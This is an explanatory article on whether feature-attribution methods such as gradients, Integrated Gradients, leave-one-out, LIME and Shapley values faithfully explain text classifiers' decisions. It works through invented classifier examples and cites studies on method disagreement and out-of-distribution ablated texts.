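# Can word-importance rankings explain a text classifier's decisions?

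## Explaining a classifier's decision by ranking its words

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "threat" and "no threat" for a chat message. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading those numbers. People who build, audit or contest such decisions therefore often score each word by how much the output changes when that word is changed or removed, rank the words by score, and treat the top words as the reason.

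### From a text to a probability

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. The next steps depend on the kind of classifier. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) studies the older kind, built on an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa. An encoder is a network already trained on a large amount of general text, and it updates each token's numbers to reflect the words around it. A pooling layer combines the results into one list, and a small final network, the classification head, turns that list into one number per label. Developers fine-tune the whole model on correctly labelled examples.

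The per-label numbers are called logits. They can take any value, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one. For label *k* with logit *z*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 2.3 for "threat" and 0 for "no threat", the probability of "threat" is about 0.91. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and a probability above it leads to an action.

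The newer kind of classifier uses a large language model. A developer writes the rules and the question into a prompt, or tunes the model for the job as Meta did with its Llama Guard family, and the model outputs a label. The model has a logit for each token in its vocabulary, so the probability of a label is the probability of the token that names it. Some developers have the model write out its reasoning first, in which case the label depends on that reasoning as well as on the message. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe platforms that use both kinds of classifier. Small, fast models process most of the content, and a language model handles ambiguous cases, such as sarcasm or complex harassment.

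The training distribution is the population of texts from which the training examples came, including how common each sort of text is. Training pushes a classifier toward correct answers on texts like these. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike any of them. The classifier still returns a probability, but its training gives little reason to trust that probability.

### Where classifiers decide about people

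Thousands of American school districts use software to monitor what students write on school accounts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican. She replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. The software flagged it, officers arrested her that morning, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother complained that the technology picks up words and ignores context. This is a claim about the basis for the software's decision, and someone might use a word ranking to support or rebut it. In Lawrence, Kansas, the same product raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. One former student there said it had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay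 contained the words "mental health".

Hospitals have begun to use classifiers on clinical notes, but live systems are still uncommon. Most of the 47 studies in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text* are retrospective. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a live system that ran at the University of Wisconsin from March to October 2023. A neural network estimated each patient's risk of opioid use disorder from medical concepts that another program extracted from the notes. If the probability was above 0.05, an alert appeared when a clinician opened the chart. The system produced 4,328 alerts across 157 hospital stays, and clinicians dismissed 3,789 of them without recording a reason. The team used the attribution method Integrated Gradients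 to see which concepts drove the predictions.

The largest deployments are in content moderation. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move more enforcement on Facebook and Instagram to advanced AI systems, while people would keep a key role in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced roughly half of the company's human moderation requests in 2025 and that Meta planned to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta says the models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10 percent more violations. Employees in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) say that the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English,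 and remove legitimate posts from users who then have few ways to appeal, though Meta responds that users can appeal.

### A flagged message and its ranking

Suppose a classifier gives the invented message "Touch my lunch again and I will kill you" a probability of 0.91 for "threat". We delete each word in turn, rerun the classifier and record how far the probability falls. The numbers below are also invented.

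| Word deleted | Probability of "threat" without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| kill | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| you | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| will | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| I | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| again | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Touch | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| my | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| and | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| lunch | 0.94 | −0.03 |

Each fall is a feature attribution, a score that is supposed to measure how much one word of one input contributed to the output. The sorted list is an importance ranking. This scoring method is called leave-one-out, and it is the simplest way to compute ablation scores, which all come from removing words. The negative score for "lunch" means that removing the word raises the classifier's confidence that there is a threat.

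The other family, sensitivity scores, uses the gradient instead of removing anything. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the numbers representing a word change very slightly. Both families usually give local explanations, which cover a single decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset.

A moderator who sees "kill" ranked so far ahead will conclude that the classifier flagged the message because of that word. The moderator will also tend to believe that the classifier took "kill" to mean violence, missed the joke, would have passed the message without the word, and will flag other messages containing it. Only the belief about the message without "kill" is close to anything the table shows, and the table covers just one way of removing the word. Zafar and colleagues note that it is common to show users only the few most important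 words, so readers tend to see less than a full table.

In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) examine a BERT classifier that correctly and confidently labelled an Amazon review as negative. They ranked the review's words with LIME, a widely used method that deletes many random sets of words and fits a simple additive model to the classifier's outputs. The top words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which has much to do with a bad review. Tung and colleagues conclude that the classifier was right for a bad reason.

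Tung and colleagues also tested the classifier on edited reviews. Deleting some of the highlighted words turned the prediction positive, and inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review turned that one negative. But when they replaced the highlighted words of the first review with synonyms ("through" became "by", "the" became "this"), the prediction stayed negative. They interpret this as a prediction that withstands rewording and still rests on irrelevant words. The synonyms may indeed have carried the same signal. But the classifier may also have been reacting partly to the damage that deletion and insertion did to the sentences, in which case the four words poorly explain why it called the original review negative. The ranking alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

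### Where the approach came from

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the logic back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which attributes a difference in outcome between two cases to the only circumstance in which they differ. In machine learning, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed a general version in 2008. They defined a feature's contribution as the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction when that feature takes other values.

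Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied the idea to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, to test whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Part of an image can produce a strong signal inside a network without having the largest effect on its output, which is one reason to measure the output directly.

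Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the method to words. They trained three recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sentence word by word) on sentences from film reviews. They scored a word's importance by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased the word. They then averaged each word's scores over all the test sentences that contained it, which gave a global ranking for each network. "Masterpiece" came first in two of the rankings and tenth in the third. In single sentences, some words scored below zero. For example, erasing "revelatory" from a review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance" helped the network reach the correct label, which was negative.

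Li and colleagues offered erasure both as a way to explain decisions and as a tool for finding errors. The scores can be much less reliable when used to find errors, because a misleading hint costs a developer only a few hours, whereas a student given a misleading reason for an accusation may have no other information to rely on. By 2020, Covert and colleagues had fitted 26 existing methods into one framework based on removing parts of the input. They describe gradient methods as a related case in which the change to the input is infinitely small.

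### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation can satisfy its readers and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the program reasoned. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it.

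An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when content words are highlighted and distrust it when punctuation is. They would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because someone who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. In the table above, "kill" looks right because a person would have picked it too, but this is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

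They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and this view of faithfulness.

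### The argument in six premises

The step from "'kill' ranks first" to "the decision rested on 'kill'" feels immediate, but it needs all of the following.

1. The score measures what the output depends on. A gradient records the reaction to a tiny shift in a word's numbers, and a deletion records the reaction to losing the word. The two can produce different orders, and it is not obvious which of them, if either, matches what a reader means by "rested on".

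2. Removing a word takes away its information and does nothing else. Without "kill", the message reads "Touch my lunch again and I will you". Some of the fall of 0.77 may be a reaction to broken English. This is Mill's condition that the two cases differ in one circumstance only.

3. Words can be scored separately although they depend on one another. If a message contains both "kill" and "murder", deleting either one may change little, and both then score low. Jacovi and Goldberg call the underlying idea the linearity assumption, report that explanations by highlighted words rely on it, and decline to endorse it.

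4. The ranking does not hinge on accidents of training or computation. Zafar and colleagues compared copies of a classifier that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. The copies agreed on the vast majority of labels and often disagreed about the most important words.

5. Someone has checked the ranking against something independent of it. A popular test deletes the top-ranked words and watches whether the prediction changes, which repeats the operation that produced an ablation score in the first place. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* states the general requirement, that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

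6. The reader's conclusion follows from the ranking. Even a flawless score for "kill" in this message leaves open whether the classifier will flag "this queue is killing me", and whether it would have flagged the same threat in other words.

Some of these premises concern only one family of scores. Gradient scores, for example, are computed without deleting words, so the worry about broken sentences barely applies to them, but there is more doubt about whether they measure the right thing. The last premise can fail even when the other five hold. The scores may be accurate, stable and well tested, and the moderator may still believe something about the classifier that no score of this type could establish.

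## What sensitivity scores and ablation scores measure

According to Premise 1, a word's score measures what the output depends on. Researchers use at least six standard scores for this, and these can differ in size, sign and ranking for the same classifier and text, even when computed correctly.

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the classifier output we choose to measure, such as the probability of "threat" or its logit. The embedding $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$.

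### Scores from the gradient

The plainest sensitivity score is the gradient itself:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A program runs the classifier once on the text, then works backwards through the network to calculate the rate at which the output changes with each number in the embedding $x_i$. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so each token gets hundreds of rates, which must be combined into one score. A common choice is the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). It is never negative, so it can show that the output is sensitive to "kill" but not whether the word pushes the output toward "threat" or away from it.

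Gradient times input keeps the direction. It multiplies each rate by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

$$R_i = \sum_k x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

This estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the output changes at a constant rate, which it often doesn't. *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language models, warns that plain gradients can saturate, which means that the output has levelled off and a small change no longer affects it. Suppose a word adds $6\cdot\min(1, 2t)$ to the logit, where $t$ is the strength of its embedding. At full strength ($t=1$) the gradient is zero, yet removing the word lowers the logit by 6. A second word that adds $3t$ would rank higher by gradient, even though removing it lowers the logit by only 3.

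Integrated Gradients is a response to this problem. It starts from a baseline $x'$, often a list of zeros for every token, moves in a straight line to the real text, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For an embedding, the program does this for each number and adds the results to get the token's score. The scores of all the tokens then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, and the saturated word's score is 6 again.

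The drawback is that the scores now depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a small example in which the output is $x_1 x_2$ and both inputs equal 1. Starting from (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½. Starting from (1, 0), it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changes along the path. Both results are correct, but the first divides the credit for raising both inputs from 0 to 1, while the second covers only the effect of raising $x_2$ when $x_1$ is already 1.

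### Scores from removing words

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe three choices involved in ablation scores: how to remove features, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the effects.

To remove a word, a program can replace it with zeros, a fixed default, or a substitute generated by another model. It can also average the classifier's output over many substitutes, chosen either without regard to the remaining words (a marginal value function) or based on them (a conditional value function).

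The output can be the probability of a label, its log-odds, or a measure of error against the true label, and this choice changes what the scores explain. The erasure scores of Li and colleagues used the log-likelihood of the correct label, so they measured what helped the network predict the correct label. But when a user disputes a moderation decision, the correct label is itself in dispute. Gradient methods involve the same choice. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) defines separate gradient scores for a token's influence on one logit, on the whole distribution of possible next tokens, and on the model's uncertainty.

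For the summary, let $D$ be the set of all $d$ words in the text, and let $u(S)$ be the watched output when only the words in $S$ remain. Leave-one-out uses two values of $u$ for each word:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D\setminus\{i\})$$

LIME, with its many random deletions, uses far more. It gives each ablated text (what is left after a deletion) a weight $\pi(S)$, usually higher for texts closer to the original, and chooses the additive model with the smallest weighted error:

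$$\min_{b_0,\dots,b_d}\ \sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(u(S)-b_0-\sum_{i\in S}b_i\Big)^2+\Omega(b_1,\dots,b_d)$$

The coefficient $b_i$ is the word's score. The last term is a penalty that often sets small coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Start with an empty text, add the words one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output rises when word $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

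$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. As Sarpong and Commey explain, this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total change in output, interchangeable words score the same, a word that never changes anything scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores. The theorem holds for any given $u$, so it doesn't help with the first two choices, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to prefer Shapley values.

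Most of the choices can be swapped for alternatives. In the longer version of their paper, Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the parts of existing ones. A reader who knows only that an audit used "an ablation method" therefore knows very little about what it measured.

### A fraud filter with two words

Suppose a bank's filter looks for two words in payment messages and computes the logit for "fraud" as

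$$z = -2 + 6\cdot\text{wire} + 3\cdot\text{urgent}$$

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The whole mechanism is in plain view and removing a word does no other damage, so any differences between the scores come from the scores themselves. The filter can meet four cases:

| Words present | Logit | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.119 |
| urgent | 1 | 0.731 |
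| wire | 4 | 0.982 |
| both | 7 | 0.999 |

In a message containing both "wire" and "urgent", deleting "wire" lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.731, a fall of 0.268. Deleting "urgent" lowers it to 0.982, a fall of 0.017. The same deletions lower the logit by 6 and 3, respectively.

Each Shapley value averages a word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding "wire" first raises the probability by 0.863, from 0.119 to 0.982. Adding it second raises the probability by the 0.268 found earlier. The average is 0.565, and the same calculation for "urgent" gives 0.314. The two values add up to 0.880, the difference in probability between the empty message and the full one.

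| Score | Output watched | wire | urgent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | probability | 0.268 | 0.017 | 16 to 1 |
| Leave-one-out | logit | 6 | 3 | 2 to 1 |
| Shapley value | probability | 0.565 | 0.314 | 1.8 to 1 |
| LIME | probability | 0.466 | 0.215 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from the empty message | probability | 0.587 | 0.293 | 2 to 1 |
| Gradient | probability | 0.005 | 0.003 | 2 to 1 |

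(The LIME row uses all four cases and no penalty, and halves a case's weight for each missing word.)

The output is close to 1, where the probability curve is almost flat, and this explains most of the table. Both gradients are close to zero, so someone who saw only the gradients might conclude that neither word matters, although the probability would be 0.119 without both words. Leave-one-out on the probability also makes "urgent" look negligible, because "wire" alone already raises the probability most of the way to 1.

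The order is the same in every row. For leave-one-out and the gradient, switching between probability and logit could not have changed it, because in a two-label classifier the probability rises whenever the logit does. Switching could change the order for Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients when words interact, because these methods combine changes from different parts of the curve relating logit to probability.

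The sizes of the scores still matter, because explanation tools often show them as bars or shades of colour. If the ratio is 16 to 1, an investigator will say that the filter flagged the message because of "wire". If it is 1.8 to 1, the investigator will naturally conclude that the filter needed both words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models such as Llama and Mistral. Different methods produce scores with different averages, so a test that uses the sizes of the scores can favour one method for reasons unrelated to its quality.

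None of the scores depends on the bank's threshold either. If the bank flags anything above 0.5, deleting either word leaves the message flagged, so either "wire" or "urgent" was enough without the other. If the threshold is 0.9, deleting "wire" clears the message but deleting "urgent" does not. The scores are the same at both thresholds, even though the decision required "wire" only at 0.9.

### A negation that changes the order

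Now suppose a classifier looks for complaints in customer reviews, and its logit is

$$z = -2 + 4\cdot\text{slow} - 3\cdot\text{good} + 1\cdot\text{not} + 4\cdot(\text{not}\times\text{good})$$

By itself, "good" counts against a complaint. The last term applies only when "not" also appears, and it more than cancels the effect of "good". A review that reads "slow, not good" has a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98.

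| Score on the logit | slow | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients from the empty text | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Leave-one-out ranks "not" first because deleting it, which leaves "slow, good", lowers the logit by 5. The Shapley value averages this with the orders in which "not" is added before "good", when it has nothing to negate and adds only 1. The average is 3, so "slow" ranks first instead. The score for "good" also changes sign between the two methods. The rankings differ on the probability too, where leave-one-out gives "not" 0.71 and "slow" 0.48, while the Shapley values are 0.38 and 0.57.

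With this formula, the gradient matches leave-one-out exactly and Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value, so each sensitivity score agrees with an ablation score rather than with the other sensitivity score. This is partly because the formula is so simple, and in a real network all four may differ. Still, knowing whether a score is based on sensitivity or ablation is not enough to predict its ranking.

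LIME can rank either "slow" or "not" first, depending on a weight setting that few readers of an explanation ever see. If each missing word halves the weight of an ablated text, "not" scores 3.67 and ranks behind "slow", but if each missing word cuts the weight to a quarter, "not" scores 4.2 and ranks first. Both figures assume that LIME uses every possible deletion and no penalty.

The right ranking depends on what the reader wants to know. Leave-one-out measures how the classifier's score would change if the same review didn't contain "not". Shapley values divide the difference in score between this review and an empty one among the words. They average each word's effect over many partial versions of the review, including ones with "good" but without "not", which the customer never wrote. LIME's coefficient is a word's average effect across partly deleted versions of the text. Integrated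 Gradients also divides up a difference in score, but along a single path from a chosen baseline. The gradient shows where the classifier is most sensitive to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the words. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't correspond to any edit a person could make, because replacing "not" with another word changes those numbers by more than a tiny amount.

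Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Each score measures a kind of dependence, but "the decision rested on this word" does not specify which kind. Anyone who presents a ranking has to specify it, including which output they measured and what they compared the text with.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for sentiment classifiers, Integrated Gradients consistently highlighted adjectives, negations and intensifiers, while SHAP, a widely used package for approximating Shapley values, often gave noisy results for individual tokens. The paper favours Integrated Gradients partly because its highlights match human intuition. This match makes the highlights plausible, but the example above shows that a competent method could reasonably rank a negation lower.

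### How much the methods disagree on real text

In the most recent comparison, pairs of methods shared on average fewer than half of their top 20 tokens. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) examined a classifier that sorts medical abstracts into five disease categories. It compared five methods: SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out with a mask token, gradient times input, and gradients multiplied by attention weights (the numbers that control how much one token draws on another). For each pair of methods, the overlap was the number of tokens in both top-20 lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.27, or eight or nine shared tokens for two full lists of 20.

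Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods from the same family agree more, and that agreement is higher in the categories where the classifier is more accurate. The evidence for both conclusions is thin. SHAP and LIME had an average overlap of 0.31, but gradient times input and leave-one-out, which come from different families, reached 0.29. SHAP and leave-one-out, which both remove words, had an overlap of only 0.25. The comparison also used only five abstracts, one per category, which the team chose because they contained clear medical vocabulary and the classifier had labelled them correctly. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of output, since the leave-one-out scores were based on a probability and the gradient scores on a logit. The methods did agree on some words, with all five selecting "metastatic" in the cancer abstract and "liver" in the digestive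 one.

Agreement between methods varies similarly for hate-speech classifiers. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared whole rankings on posts in English and in a mix of Hindi and English. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The two methods that agreed most, attention and gradient times input, reached about 0.45, so if there were no ties they ordered roughly 72 percent of pairs the same way. LIME's agreement with the other methods was near zero or negative. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME scoring whole words while the others score parts of words. They also gave LIME only 128 ablated texts per post, so sampling noise may explain some of the gap.

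Other results are more favourable. *PLEX* (2025) introduces a method that explains a classifier's decisions without perturbing the text, and compares it with LIME on emotion detection. The two methods chose the same top word nearly 80 percent of the time, but the overlap fell to 55 percent for the top two words and about 50 percent for the top three. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient score ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 on a sentiment task. Those scores were for features inside the model, and word scores may behave differently. Methods probably agree most when one word makes the answer obvious, as "furious" might in a sentence about anger, but that is also when people least need an explanation.

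Disagreement could also come from quirks of the methods that are unrelated to what each one measures. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such quirks by training classifiers on meaningless strings of 20 tokens, such as random runs of full stops and commas, with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no position in the string should have mattered more than another. They recorded the position of the token that each of six methods ranked first. The plain gradient differed most from the other methods in five of six comparisons, and in one type of classifier it strongly favoured the start of the string.

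Kamp and colleagues attribute this to the method, since all six methods scored the same classifiers. That is reasonable, but random labels guarantee only that the data contain no useful evidence. The trained network may still be more sensitive to its first token than to its tenth, in which case the gradient would accurately measure something the other methods don't.

An experiment on language models gives the best support for the claim that the methods measure different things. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) had two Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. It scored the words of each question for their influence on the answer and on the explanation, and trained the models to bring the two sets of scores closer together. The gains in consistency carried over to new subject areas but not between LIME and a version of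 Integrated Gradients, so a model could become more consistent by one measure without becoming more consistent by the other. If the two methods were noisy measurements of the same underlying importance, some of the improvement should have shown up in both.

### What each score costs

People often choose a score by how much computation it takes. The table shows how many times the classifier runs for the nine-word threat about lunch and for a 200-word post, when the program scores whole words.

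| Score | Nine words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 run forwards and 1 backwards | the same |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 run forwards and 1 backwards per step, often 15 to 25 steps | the same |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 201 |
| LIME | as many as the user chooses, often 128 to 1,000 | the same |
| Exact Shapley values | 512 | about 10⁶⁰ |

Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every subset of the words, which Sarpong and Commey consider practical only up to around 20 features. Longer texts therefore need an approximation. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026), a study of dementia detection from speech transcripts, allowed SHAP 500 evaluations per transcript, and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues allowed 1,000 per abstract. Users also choose how many evaluations LIME makes, and fewer evaluations give noisier scores.

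A few hundred runs take little time with a small encoder but can be impractical with a large language model. Admoni and colleagues note that an earlier study based on SHAP covered only about 100 examples because of the computation required. They instead used LIME with 500 samples and Integrated Gradients with 25 steps, which let them cover more than 85,000 decisions. To attach such a LIME ranking to every appeal, a platform would have to run its classifier 500 more times per appeal. If the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, each of those runs may also need new reasoning, because the original reasoning was based on the full message.

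Gradients take far less computation than ablation, but they require access to the model's internals. A company that rents a language model through an online service usually lacks this access, as do outside auditors and people whose messages the system flagged. They can still compute ablation scores by deleting words and resubmitting the text, if the service returns probabilities along with the label.

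One way to reduce the computation is to score larger units. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that group tokens into phrases, sentences or paragraphs, so that there are fewer combinations to try. This suits a long document when the reader wants to know which passage mattered. With "slow, not good", the whole phrase would get a single score, so "slow" and "not" would no longer be ranked against each other.

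## Ablated texts are unlike the texts the classifier was trained on

Premise 2, that removing a word takes away only its information, is more plausible for some words than for others. The threat about lunch still reads naturally without "again", but removing the verb after "will" leaves "Touch my lunch again and I will you", which almost nobody would send.

An input is out-of-distribution when it does not come from the distribution that supplied the training data. For a fine-tuned model, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) takes the training data to be the fine-tuning data. This matters for BERT because its general training consisted largely of guessing the words behind a special mask token, which appears in none of the film reviews or chat messages later used to fine-tune it as a classifier.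 Some ablated texts are much further from the training data than others.

### Lost information or unfamiliar input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if accuracy falls after someone removes part of every input, we can't tell why from the fall alone. The missing part may have carried information, or the damaged inputs may be too unlike the training data.

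The accuracy of a network trained on intact ImageNet photographs dropped from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced with an average colour. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify them.

The effect seems to be smaller for text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report results for MNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 87.8 percent on intact sentences and 72.8 percent with every noun removed. A copy both trained and tested without nouns scored 77.7 percent. Retraining recovered about a third of the loss, compared with more than four-fifths for the photographs. On four other language tasks, it recovered between 16 and 45 percent.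 Even these shares may overstate the effect of unfamiliar text, because a retrained model can learn to use clues that the original ignored.

Hase and colleagues reply that if a single trained model's output changes after some words are replaced, the replacement must have caused the change. A model trained on texts with replaced words might have responded differently, but it would be a different model from the one whose decisions we want to explain.

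An example from Hooker and colleagues fits this reply. They generated artificial cases with 16 numbers each, only four of which were related to the label. As they replaced the other twelve, the accuracy of a fixed model fell quickly, while that of retrained models did not fall, and they treat the fixed model's drop as misleading. But all 16 numbers shared a large random disturbance, and a model fitted to all of them can use the twelve to cancel the disturbance in the four. The fixed model therefore did rely on the twelve, although another model could be just as accurate without them.

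### What readers expect a score to report

Hase and colleagues object to out-of-distribution texts for a different reason. They suggest that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model learned to treat a word as evidence. On texts unlike the training data, the model's output depends more on the network's random starting values, the order of the training examples, and settings its developers chose. Hase and colleagues call the resulting scores socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the scores don't convey the kind of information people expect.

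They give the example of a BERT model that learns sentiment from a dictionary, so every training text is a single word. To score a word, a program replaces it with the mask token, leaving only that token in the text. The model therefore gives the same output whichever word is replaced, and the dictionary contains no example of what that output should be.

Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different random seeds, agree on every word in the dictionary, and both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive". If one copy gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.97, "superb" scores 0.45 in the first copy and −0.02 in the second, where it appears to count slightly against the label.

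### Is the output still a true fact about the classifier?

Someone could accept all this and still defend the scores. A platform runs one copy of its classifier, and that copy would return 0.14 for "Touch my lunch again and I will you". People do leave words out of messages. If the output for such a message depends partly on the random seed, so does the platform's treatment of the sender.

This defence is right about that exact string, but it is weaker when a ranking is used to describe the word "kill". Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, describe a classifier that tells cows from camels. Painting over the sky in a photograph may change its output even though the sky is irrelevant to which animal is shown. They define an explanation as the smallest set of features that keeps the output almost unchanged when all other features are replaced with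 other values. For an ideal classifier and data without redundant evidence, they prove that this set matches the informative features if the classifier is robust to replacing the others. The match fails without that robustness.

An image classifier whose output changes when the sky is painted over does depend on the sky in one sense, but it may give the same output for every sky that occurs in real photographs and react only to the flat patch of paint. Similarly, a text classifier may treat "will" and "shall" alike and still react to a gap where either should be. That reaction is a poor explanation of the classifier's decision about a message that had no gap.

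We can also test the defence by removing the same word in different ways. If the score measured only the loss of the word, it would stay the same.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules and found that the choice matters a good deal. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, SNLI (which resembles MNLI) and SST-2 (the sentiment of sentences from film reviews), with ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens from the test texts and measured accuracy.

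| Replacement rule | What the model receives | Accuracy on ablated text |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | The mask token in place of each missing token | One of the two best rules |
| Attention mask | The full text, but with no information flowing from the missing tokens | One of the two best rules |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the missing embeddings | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token |
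| Marginalisation | Several versions with the gaps filled in by a language model | Often more than 10 points below the best rule |

The 10.45-point gap was for BERT on SST-2, and the 4.72-point gap was for RoBERTa on the same task. Since the share of missing tokens was the same for every rule, Hase and colleagues attribute the differences to how unfamiliar each rule makes the text. This is plausible, especially as the differences almost disappeared in models trained on ablated texts. But the mask token also indicates where words are missing and how many, which deletion does not, so some of its advantage may come from this extra information.

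The poor result for marginalisation is surprising, because filled-in texts should look the most natural. But the comparison was not quite fair. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, the other rules used a majority vote over ten random selections of tokens per text, while marginalisation used only one selection because it takes so much computation.

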